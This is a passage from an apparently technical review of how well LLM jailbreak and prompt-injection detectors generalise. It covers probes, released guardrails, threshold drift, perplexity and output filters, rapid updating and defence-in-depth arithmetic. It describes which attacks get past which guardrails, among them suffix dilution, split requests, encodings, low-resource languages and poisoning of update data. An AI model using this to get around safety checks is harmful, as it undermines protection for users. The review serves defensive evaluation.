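Fomin reports AUC gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though subtracting the published AUCs gives 7.9 to 16.9. Even the smaller gaps are serious. On Llama, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above an attack rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, since the same score can mean different things from different probes. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets. But the AUC was sometimes low within a single dataset too, such as 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables.

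The results also varied widely between datasets of the same kind and between models. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, although both datasets consist largely of direct requests. On InjecAgent, where the injection arrives in a tool's reply, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Fomin also kept out a whole category of attack at once. With both AdvBench and HarmBench missing from training, detection of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Detection of jailbreaks and hidden injections fell by only about one further point, so training on one set of jailbreaks had done little to help the probe recognise the other. Keeping out one dataset while leaving others of the same type in training may already measure most of the difficulty of a new attack type.

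### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a classifier only because of which datasets it was trained on. Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal numbers into many features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting.

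Fomin trained a probe on these features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn and recorded how much of each feature's weight survived:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) ÷ (weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 25%. Fomin counted anything below 50% as a shortcut. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma, the two models with suitable autoencoders. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

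A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Prompts therefore contain easily detected clues to their source dataset, which the probes could have used as a shortcut. This result alone doesn't show that they did, since datasets such as an archive of office mail and a set of trivia questions differ in subject as well as format.

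When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, the probe's average AUC on mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Removing them should have helped if they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

The worst remedy erased the 16 directions in the model's activations that best identified the dataset. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Erasing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to identify attacks too, which would make it hard to remove one without losing the other.

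Ordinary cross-validation greatly overstates how well these linear probes work on a new dataset, but Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets may also disagree about what counts as malicious, in which case even a very good classifier would lose accuracy on a new one.

### Do released detectors show the same gap?

Akhi found the same problem in classifiers that read the text itself, as did Zizzo and colleagues. Released guardrails are harder to test because an outsider can't easily retrain them with one dataset left out. Fomin ran them as published and compared each with the Llama probe, which was set to the same FPR and tested on datasets left out of its training. The table gives the percentage of attacks each one caught.

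| Attack type | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at same FPR (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at same FPR (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| Hidden injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Extraction of secrets | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 |

Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe detects more hidden injections than both tools at equal false-positive rates, but the table supports this only for Llama Guard. The released tools detect some types of attack better than others, as did the guardrails in the attack-family benchmarks. These figures can't show whether the tools perform worse on unfamiliar data, because some of the test prompts may have been in the tools' training data.

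Deepset's detector gives more direct evidence because its developers trained it on a known public dataset. In Akhi's tests, it caught 98.3% of the injections in the part of that dataset left out of training and flagged none of the harmless prompts. It also caught every attack in Akhi's own prompts, but it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless ones, including every ordinary document with a harmless instruction. ProtectAI's detector scored 93.6% on Akhi's prompts but caught only 37% of the injections in Deepset's dataset.

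Some classifiers do pass held-out tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a test of AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks and raised no false alarms.

All four families have the same aim, which may make them easier to recognise together. The harmless prompts were also a weaker test of generalisation than the attacks, because a single random split divided them between training and testing. A classifier could get a perfect score by flagging anything unlike the harmless prompts it was trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* guards against this by pairing some of its held-out attacks with harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording.

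### Public prompts against new ones

Another way to test released guardrails is to write prompts that cannot have been in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrails' results on 1,300 public prompts with their results on 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or as a company's security test. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

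About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop unrelated to how well it generalises. The ranges below are estimates of accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, based on Young's totals. They cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

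| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point gap disappears, so the mix of prompts explains it. Qwen3Guard's and WildGuard's gaps remain large. Granite Guardian, from IBM, had the smallest gap in the study, but a weak guardrail can have a small gap because its accuracy has little room to fall. Granite Guardian missed half the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones.

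Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or copies of them (contamination). This is plausible because many of the public jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 or 2023. The guardrail may instead have learned the typical style of public jailbreaks too closely (overfitting), without being trained on those exact prompts. Young's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and Young acknowledges that contamination remains unproven.

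The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and some are doubtful examples of harm. One asks for a refund after the return period because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and comes from a category in which Young counted most "safe" verdicts as errors. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but a guardrail trained to block dangerous content could reasonably allow both prompts.

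Qwen3Guard fell below Granite Guardian on harmful prompts. The better guardrails would probably have stayed ahead if difficulty alone explained the results, so this is weak evidence of overfitting or contamination. It is weak because Granite Guardian also flags many harmless prompts, which means it catches some attacks by blocking indiscriminately.

A better test would be to reword the public prompts while keeping their content and difficulty the same. Detection should fall sharply if contamination with exact copies explains the result, and hardly at all if difficulty does. For now, the result shows that Qwen3Guard's score on public jailbreaks is a poor guide to how it handles harmful requests in professional language.

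### When the threshold no longer fits

Most detectors give each prompt a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold on one dataset and then use it everywhere. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this practice with ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of the harmless prompts in Deepset's dataset, then kept it for other data. The table gives the guardrail pass rate (PGR).

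| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset's direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Hidden instructions to change the model's behaviour | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

All three detectors let through more than half of the attacks even on the dataset used to set the threshold, so a change of data isn't the only problem. They did much better on jailbreaks, which resemble the data their developers had in mind, and worst on hidden instructions that look harmless, such as an order to answer in emoji. The thresholds also failed to limit false alarms, with ProtectAI's detector flagging 40% of ordinary documents instead of the intended 1%.

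The detectors gave the attacks they missed scores very close to zero. Biswas measures this by averaging 1 minus the score over all missed attacks, and the result was always between 0.99 and 1. For the larger Prompt Guard, an average above 0.996 was inevitable because its threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed had to score below that. Still, with scores this low, a company that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch these attacks.

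Calibration error, a common check on a detector's scores, would also miss this problem. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the prompts scored 0.2 are attacks. On the scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an overall calibration error of just 0.062, although the average attack scored only about 0.09. When attacks are rare, low scores on them add little to the overall error. This test set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even giving every attack a score of zero could add at most 60/838, or about 0.07.

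Choosing a new threshold helps only if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless text. On hidden instructions, ProtectAI had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and it missed 99% of the attacks when Biswas reset its threshold to block 1% of the ordinary documents. A general language model that Biswas used to judge the same material missed 80.5% of the attacks at its old threshold, but its AUC was 0.91, so a better threshold could recover some of the lost detection.

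Harmless prompts can also change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal states, including GradSafe and a linear probe. They focused mainly on MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 harmful and harmless examples. With a threshold set to block 5% of curated instructions, MTK blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the target model.

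Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but detection fell sharply. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks caught across twelve types fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. MTK caught only 11% of prompts from one attack that adds an optimised suffix, despite a high AUC of 0.94, because nearly all their scores were just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them.

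Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 harmful examples in MTK's bank with prompts resembling this suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of the attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another open model, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attack and cut the average for the other types from 47.2% to 9.5%.

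## Why detection carries over to some attacks and not others

A guardrail can miss a new attack because it learned the wrong patterns from its training data, as may happen with the dataset shortcuts in the last section, or because of what it measures. For example, a perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is, so even when well tuned it can't catch a jailbreak written in ordinary prose. The table lists what guardrails examine, the property an attack must have for each check to work, and the attacks that lack it.

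| What the guardrail reads | Property it depends on | Example | Attacks that lack the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token statistics | Improbable text | Perplexity filter | All fluent attacks, including most hand-written, model-generated and multi-turn ones |
| Known attack wording | Resemblance to earlier jailbreaks | Prompt Guard | Newly written prompts; plain requests in another language |
| Meaning of the request | A harmful request stated in the prompt | WildGuard | Split or encoded requests; harmless opening messages |
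| Inferred intent | Enough clues to work out the aim | SelfDefend (intent), GuardReasoner | Multi-turn attacks whose early messages give nothing away |
| The target's internal states | Signs that the target is close to refusing | Gradient Cuff | Attacks on a target that seldom refuses |
| The output | Recognisable harm in the answer | GuardReasoner on outputs | Encoded answers; harm spread over several answers; dual-use material |

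### Improbable text

A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Optimised suffixes score much higher. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000.

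Because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, ordinary text can hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested an ordinary perplexity filter and a windowed one. Both caught every prompt from the optimiser and allowed all the plain requests in AdvBench. When the optimiser also had to keep perplexity low, its prompts got past the ordinary filter almost every time and the windowed one less reliably, but they also jailbroke the target less often. Filtering therefore still made this attack harder, even when it no longer detected the prompts.

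Fluent attacks don't face this trade-off. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and tested them on six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 test records. The records reuse the same small set of prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate attacks, but missing all 100 is still a clear failure. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split for prompt injections. The filter worked extremely well on an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly on one that produces readable text.

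Some defences instead work because removing or damaging an optimised suffix disables the attack. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens one by one from the end of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If it erases up to d tokens and the attack suffix is no longer than that, one of the shortened versions must be the harmful request without its suffix. Erase-and-Check therefore provably detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects harmful requests that have no suffix.

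The proof doesn't cover role-play jailbreaks, which have no suffix to remove. In Pratap and colleagues' test, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed the same no matter how many tokens the defence erased. SmoothLLM's random character changes, which reliably break GCG suffixes, raised the ASR of these fluent attacks in one of their case studies.

### Wording from earlier attacks

Prompt Guard recognises text that resembles the attacks Meta trained it on, which explains most of its uneven results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It blocked the attacks built on hand-written templates but missed nearly all of TAP's newly written prompts. It also missed every Bengali prompt, which is unsurprising because these are direct translations of harmful requests and contain no jailbreak wording.

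Even on hand-written jailbreaks, Prompt Guard's score depends on the threshold and the harmless prompts used for comparison. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) tested it on jailbreaks that people had shared online during 2023. Prompt Guard caught 86.9% of them when the threshold was set to block 1% of real users' harmless prompts.

### The request and the intent behind it

WildGuard and Llama Guard look for a harmful request, whatever text surrounds it. This should help against attacks that change only the surface of a prompt, such as Best-of-N, which makes random changes to capitals, punctuation and similar details until a version succeeds. A capable model can still read the request despite these changes. *Defense Against The Dark Prompts* describes a guardrail that repeatedly asks a language model whether a prompt is dangerous or manipulative. This guardrail blocked between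 99.8% and 100% of the Best-of-N prompts that had succeeded without it.

DrAttack is harder to catch because it splits the request itself into fragments. A guardrail has to put these back together, which is easier if it works out the user's intent before giving a verdict. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a guardrail built to do this. It sends each prompt to the target model and, at the same time, to a second "shadow" model with instructions to look either for a harmful passage (the direct version) or for the user's intent. The system holds the target's answer until the shadow model gives its verdict. This causes little delay for harmless prompts because the verdict is usually just "No".

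SelfDefend assumes that a language model can recognise harmful intent even in a prompt that would jailbreak it, and tests this by using the same model as target and guardrail. The average attack success rate fell to 23.6% with GPT-3.5 in both roles and to 5.0% with GPT-4, so the assumption holds much better for the stronger model.

The two versions of SelfDefend differ mainly in their instructions, so comparing them shows which attacks the intent step helps with. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, on Llama-3-8B, the direct version let through 59% of DrAttack prompts and the intent version let through 13%. For the Bengali prompts, the figures were 75% and 58%. On the other seven attacks, the two versions were within 7 percentage points of each other, and the intent version was slightly worse on ActorAttack. Summarising the intent seems to help mostly when the prompt contains a disguised request,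 and ActorAttack's opening message may not contain the request at all.

GuardReasoner takes the idea further by writing out its reasoning step by step. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained it on 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, then trained it further on hard cases. Across 13 benchmarks, its largest version had an average F1 score 20.84 points higher than Llama Guard 3 and 5.74 points higher than GPT-4o prompted to reason first. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

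Reasoning helps guardrails more against some attacks than others. GuardReasoner let through fewer Bengali prompts than the intent version of SelfDefend but more DrAttack prompts. GuardReasoner's performance also depends on the kind of text it was trained to judge. *ReasoningShield* (2025) tested guardrails on reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their final answer. The largest GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 80.6%, while a guardrail with 1 billion parameters that was trained on such traces scored 87.5%. The comparison comes from the smaller guardrail's own developers, but it suggests that training on the relevant kind of text can matter more than size.

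### The target's own reaction

Gradient Cuff measures how much tiny changes to a prompt would alter the target model's tendency to refuse, rather than judging the prompt's wording or meaning directly. An ordinary question about cooking is far from anything the model would refuse, so tiny changes make little difference. A jailbreak may get a forbidden request only just past the model's safety training, so a tiny change can bring the refusal back.

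Gradient Cuff relies on the target model's own tendency to refuse, so it can detect a disguised attack if the target can interpret the prompt. With Llama as the target, it blocked far more of the Bengali prompts than WildGuard did. But the method needs a target that tends to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues replaced Llama with Vicuna, the share of attacks that got past Gradient Cuff (its PGR) rose from 13% to 83% for DrAttack and from 48% to 100% for LLM-Fuzzer. The method also has little to measure when a multi-turn attack opens with a message that seems harmless.

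### Can an output check stop everything?

Every successful jailbreak ends in harmful output, so a guardrail that checks the output should be able to stop any attack, including those not yet invented. Results on Vicuna-13B give this argument some support. The table shows the ASR with no guardrail and with GuardReasoner checking outputs.

| Attack | No guardrail | GuardReasoner on outputs |
|---|---|---|
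| GCG | 89% | 3% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 1% |
| TAP | 53% | 6% |
| JailbreakHub | 47% | 5% |
| MultiJail, Bengali | 25% | 6% |
| ActorAttack | 24% | 10% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 48% |
| X-Teaming | 96% | 90% |

The same check kept the success rates of seven very different attacks at or below 10%, but LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming still succeeded often. One possible reason is that the judge, GPT-4o, was given the attacker's goal to compare with the answer, whereas the guardrail, GuardReasoner, received only the conversation. An answer can fulfil a harmful goal without looking harmful when the goal is unknown. Both attacks also generate new prompts until one works, which gives them more chances to get an answer past the guardrail. Repeated attempts can't be the whole explanation, since TAP also revises its prompts and its success rate was only 6%.

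The argument for output checks also holds only if the harm is visible in a single response, the guardrail's policy covers that harm, and the guardrail can read the output.

An attacker can get around the first by asking for harmless-looking pieces and assembling them later. DrAttack has the target assemble the pieces, but if the attacker assembles them instead, each answer may be harmless on its own. The benchmark can't measure how well this works, because it counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives a response the top score for harm.

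A monitor that follows the whole conversation might notice the pattern. Pratap and colleagues tested one that scores each message, with a positive score for signs of harm and a negative one for signs of innocence, and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest message)

The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and four messages score −0.5, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.6. The total can't fall below 0, so it goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, and the monitor doesn't stop the conversation. In Pratap and colleagues' test, the monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. They chose the scoring rule themselves because the published design for this kind of monitor doesn't specify one, so another rule might do better. But any rule that scores messages separately will have trouble if each message looks innocent.

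Dual-use material is hard to set a policy for. An explanation of how a computer virus spreads can help a security student or a criminal, and when the text they want is identical, a policy has to block it for both or allow it for both. Better detection doesn't settle which to choose, because the harm depends on what the reader does with the answer.

The assumption that the guardrail can read the output is easier to test. On Vicuna, the Bengali attack had an ASR of 25.4% with no guardrail, 24.8% when Llama Guard checked outputs and 19.4% when WildGuard did. The judge scored these answers as fully harmful, so the harm was recognisable. If Vicuna answered in Bengali, which seems likely, the two guardrails probably couldn't read the answers well enough to detect the harm. Answers in a cipher would cause the same problem.

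The guardrail must also read the output before the user does. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check on the finished text comes too late to prevent harm. Partly for this reason, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that a developer can detect harmful answers only after sending them.

### When the target understands more than the guardrail

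An attack in an unusual language or format works only if the target model can interpret it. A guardrail that can also interpret the prompt has a chance to block it, so the attack is most dangerous when the target can interpret the prompt but the guardrail can't.

The first version of Llama Guard missed nearly all the Bengali prompts, but this did little harm with Llama-3-8B as the target, because it gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of them even with no guardrail. A target with better Bengali and equally weak safety training in that language would give harmful answers to many more. Developers often use a small guardrail to save time and money, so the gap between the target's abilities and the guardrail's can widen whenever they upgrade the target and keep the old guardrail.

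Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of format alone in *AdaptiveGuard*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 100 harmful requests, each in its original form and in three disguised versions.

| Form of the request | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT, which splits the request inside a template | 50% |
| Code Chameleon, which hides it in program code | 20% |
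| Base64 encoding | 12% |

The underlying requests were the same each time, so the disguise caused the drop. Llama Guard 4's perfect score on Base64 requests suggests that better guardrails can close part of this gap.

Prompt length can create a similar gap. Prompt Guard accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Piet and colleagues had to split longer prompts and use the highest score from any part. Llama Guard 2 accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and Peng and colleagues cut out the middle of anything longer. A target model that accepts longer prompts will then process text that the guardrail never checked.

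One remedy is to use a second copy of the target as the guardrail, as in the GPT-4 version of SelfDefend. The guardrail can then understand whatever the target can, but the company has to pay for a large model twice. To reduce the cost, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. The small model matched the GPT-4 version in their tests, even when protecting much larger models. But those tests covered known attacks, and a small model may still fail on a format that only the large one can read.

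### Learning from each new attack

A developer who can't build a guardrail that works against every attack can try to update one quickly as new attacks appear. Peng and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name Rapid Response. When the developer discovers a successful jailbreak, a language model summarises how it works and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The developer then trains the guardrail on these variants and on harmless prompts.

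For each of six attack strategies, including ciphers and a multi-turn attack, Peng and colleagues trained the guardrail Llama Guard 2 on one real example and up to 1,000 generated variants. They then reset its threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data the same. Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts from the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code after training on other encodings. Refusals of real users' harmless prompts rose only slightly.

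Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. The average ASR was 12% when the guardrail was trained only on repeated copies of the real examples, and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variants. Search patterns, which match only particular wording, worked well on the original strategies but, as one would expect, lost more of their effect on the altered versions.

Some of the variants were faulty. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had turned into a request for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. Training a guardrail to treat such prompts as attacks could make it block harmless ones. The variants also all came from strategies the guardrail had already seen, so the 93.6% reduction doesn't show how well it would handle a new strategy.

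### Updating without human labels

Piet and colleagues asked whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks without people labelling them. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering ten months of 2023. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, simulated users chose prompts from a jailbreak website according to each prompt's popularity at the time. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

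The researchers then had the detector label each week's prompts itself and retrained it on those labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never updated. Retraining on human labels gave the same 99.7%.

Retraining a detector on its own labels depends on jailbreaks changing slowly. The detector must already recognise a new jailbreak to label it correctly, and any attack it labels harmless becomes misleading training data. Starting with only one week of human-labelled data and retraining monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as the 95.5% it caught without updates. It also generalised poorly to optimised attacks, which were absent from the dataset. Among prompts that had produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from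 GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

To detect unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues added a method called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does. If a response looks harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. The system replaces that request with ten others, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

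Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts without training on either. It carries over to these attacks because it detects an effect that general-purpose jailbreaks share, however they are worded. It can miss a jailbreak written for a single request, because the attack stops working when the request is replaced. It also works only after the target model has produced a harmful answer, so it is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them the first time.

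AdaptiveGuard, the system Yang and colleagues built, looks for unusual prompts and learns from those. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, f(x). It then measures how far the prompt is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

distance to class c = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the class average, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and move together. A difference therefore counts for more in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. If a prompt is far from both averages, the system treats it as new and updates itself.

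In a test with ten types of jailbreak, the system flagged 992 of 1,050 attack prompts as unusual. It then learned from these one at a time. For half of the attack types, it reached its best detection rate within two updates, but the slowest type took 38. Base64 and Zulu prompts were among the hardest to learn.

All the unusual prompts in this test were attacks, so a system that learned to block everything unusual would have done just as well. Real users also send unusual prompts that are harmless, such as Base64 text from a program or a question in Zulu, and the distance measure can't tell them apart from attacks. Akhi's repaired classifier mistakenly blocked harmless encoded prompts.

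### Delay and forgetting

Training can be very fast (one AdaptiveGuard update took 0.6 seconds), so most of the delay is likely to come from noticing that an attack has succeeded, deciding what to train on, and testing the new guardrail before release. With the weekly schedule Piet and colleagues used, a new jailbreak could circulate for up to a week before the next update, and longer if the detector failed to recognise it.

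How much this matters depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid updating suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious harm, but that it is not enough where one answer can cause a disaster. Rapid updating also works better if well-meaning users tend to find and report jailbreaks before criminals use them.

An update can also make a guardrail worse at classifying prompts it used to classify correctly. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating AdaptiveGuard. Changing all its parameters reduced its F1 on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts to 80%. Training only a small set of added parameters kept it at 85%, and the two methods detected new attacks almost equally well.

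They also updated one copy of the guardrail on all ten attack types in turn, and it reached 100% detection on each. But they tested each type just after the guardrail had learned it, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth. Tehabsim and colleagues found this kind of loss when they updated the MTK detector on Mistral. Piet and colleagues reduce the risk by retraining on all the earlier data every time, but the dataset and the compute needed for training then keep growing.

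Automatic updating also lets attackers change the guardrail. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that corrupting 1% of the training data can make the updated classifier block harmless prompts or miss jailbreaks. The paper also reports that production systems, including Anthropic's, use Rapid Response.

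## The argument for stacking defences and what it assumes

Every practical guardrail tested so far misses some attacks, and updating a guardrail can't help against a new attack until someone has noticed it. Developers therefore often stack several defences, so that a jailbreak has to get past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth and have long used it in nuclear plants and other dangerous systems.

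Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it for preventing misuse. They calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, meaning that one failure makes the others no more likely, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. If all ten always fail together, the risk stays at 10%. Dung and Mai are writing about methods for making AI systems safe in general, but the same arithmetic applies to guardrails.

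### Five premises

The argument for stacking defences so that any layer can block a request has five premises, and different conclusions depend on different premises.

| Premise | Meaning | Conclusion that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Different failures | The layers miss different attacks and, in the strongest version, miss them independently | Miss rates multiply, so two 10% layers leave 1% |
| Added coverage | Each new layer blocks something that all the others miss | The new layer reduces attack success |
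| Compatibility | Each layer still works when the others are present | Tests of single layers also apply to the stack |
| Tolerable false positives | Users can live with the extra blocking of harmless requests | The stack is worth using |
| Fixed attacks | Attackers do not adjust to the stack | Test results will hold against real attackers |

Stacking guardrails can help even when their misses aren't independent. Suppose two guardrails each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and the second blocks 30 of the 100 that get past the first. Together they miss 70, which is fewer than either misses alone, though independence would have left only 10. To reduce successful attacks, a company needs compatible guardrails that each catch some attacks the other misses. Independence is needed only to justify multiplying the two miss rates and claiming that just 1% of attacks get through.

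Adding a second guardrail also may not help even when the two fail on different inputs. If one guardrail misses 50 attacks and another misses the same 50 plus 200 more, their failures differ on 200 attacks, but adding the weaker guardrail to the stronger one blocks nothing new.

Adding guardrails can block more harmless requests as well as more attacks. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of checks on the actions that AI agents propose, Yang (2026) points out that an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, whereas a single layer can cause a false alarm. Five guardrails that each block 2% of harmless requests will together block 9.6% if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they all block the same ones. Layers whose errors overlap therefore let through more attacks than independent layers, but block fewer harmless requests.

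### What overlap costs

Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two layers tested on the same inputs, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The residual, which is the share of attacks that gets past both, is then exactly:

residual = p1 p2 + ρ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the share of attacks that both layers would miss if their misses were independent. The second is the extra share that both miss because their misses are correlated. By the definition of correlation, this extra share is ρ times the product of the two layers' standard deviations. The square root in the formula is that product, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

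If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.4, that share is 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent but less than half of what one layer would let through alone. A negative correlation brings the share below 1%, and at −0.11, the lowest value possible here, no attack gets past both layers.

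Yang converts such results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that every layer misses. For two layers with miss rates p1 and p2, the geometric mean is √(p1 p2). These two figures give the number of independent layers, each with that mean miss rate, that would let through the same share of attacks as the real stack.

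| Correlation between two 10% layers | Attacks that both miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

One pair in Yang's study comes close to the middle row. Two language models judging agents' actions each missed 10.5% of the dangerous ones. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. They actually did so 5.2% of the time, so together they were worth about 1.32 independent layers.

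The count measures how independent the layers are, not how many attacks they stop. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as two full layers, but together they let 25% through, far more than the 4.6% for the correlated pair in the table.

Unequal miss rates can also make a useless layer look useful. Suppose one layer misses 2% of attacks and another misses 20%, including all of that 2%. The weaker layer adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.29 and the pair counts as 1.42 layers. Two layers can reach a correlation of 1 only if their miss rates are equal. When p1 is the smaller rate, the limits are:

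highest possible correlation = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

lowest possible number of equivalent layers = ln(p1) / ln(√(p1 p2))

Yang reports these limits next to the measured values so that readers can see when a pair is as redundant as it could be despite a modest correlation.

### Why separate layers make the same mistakes

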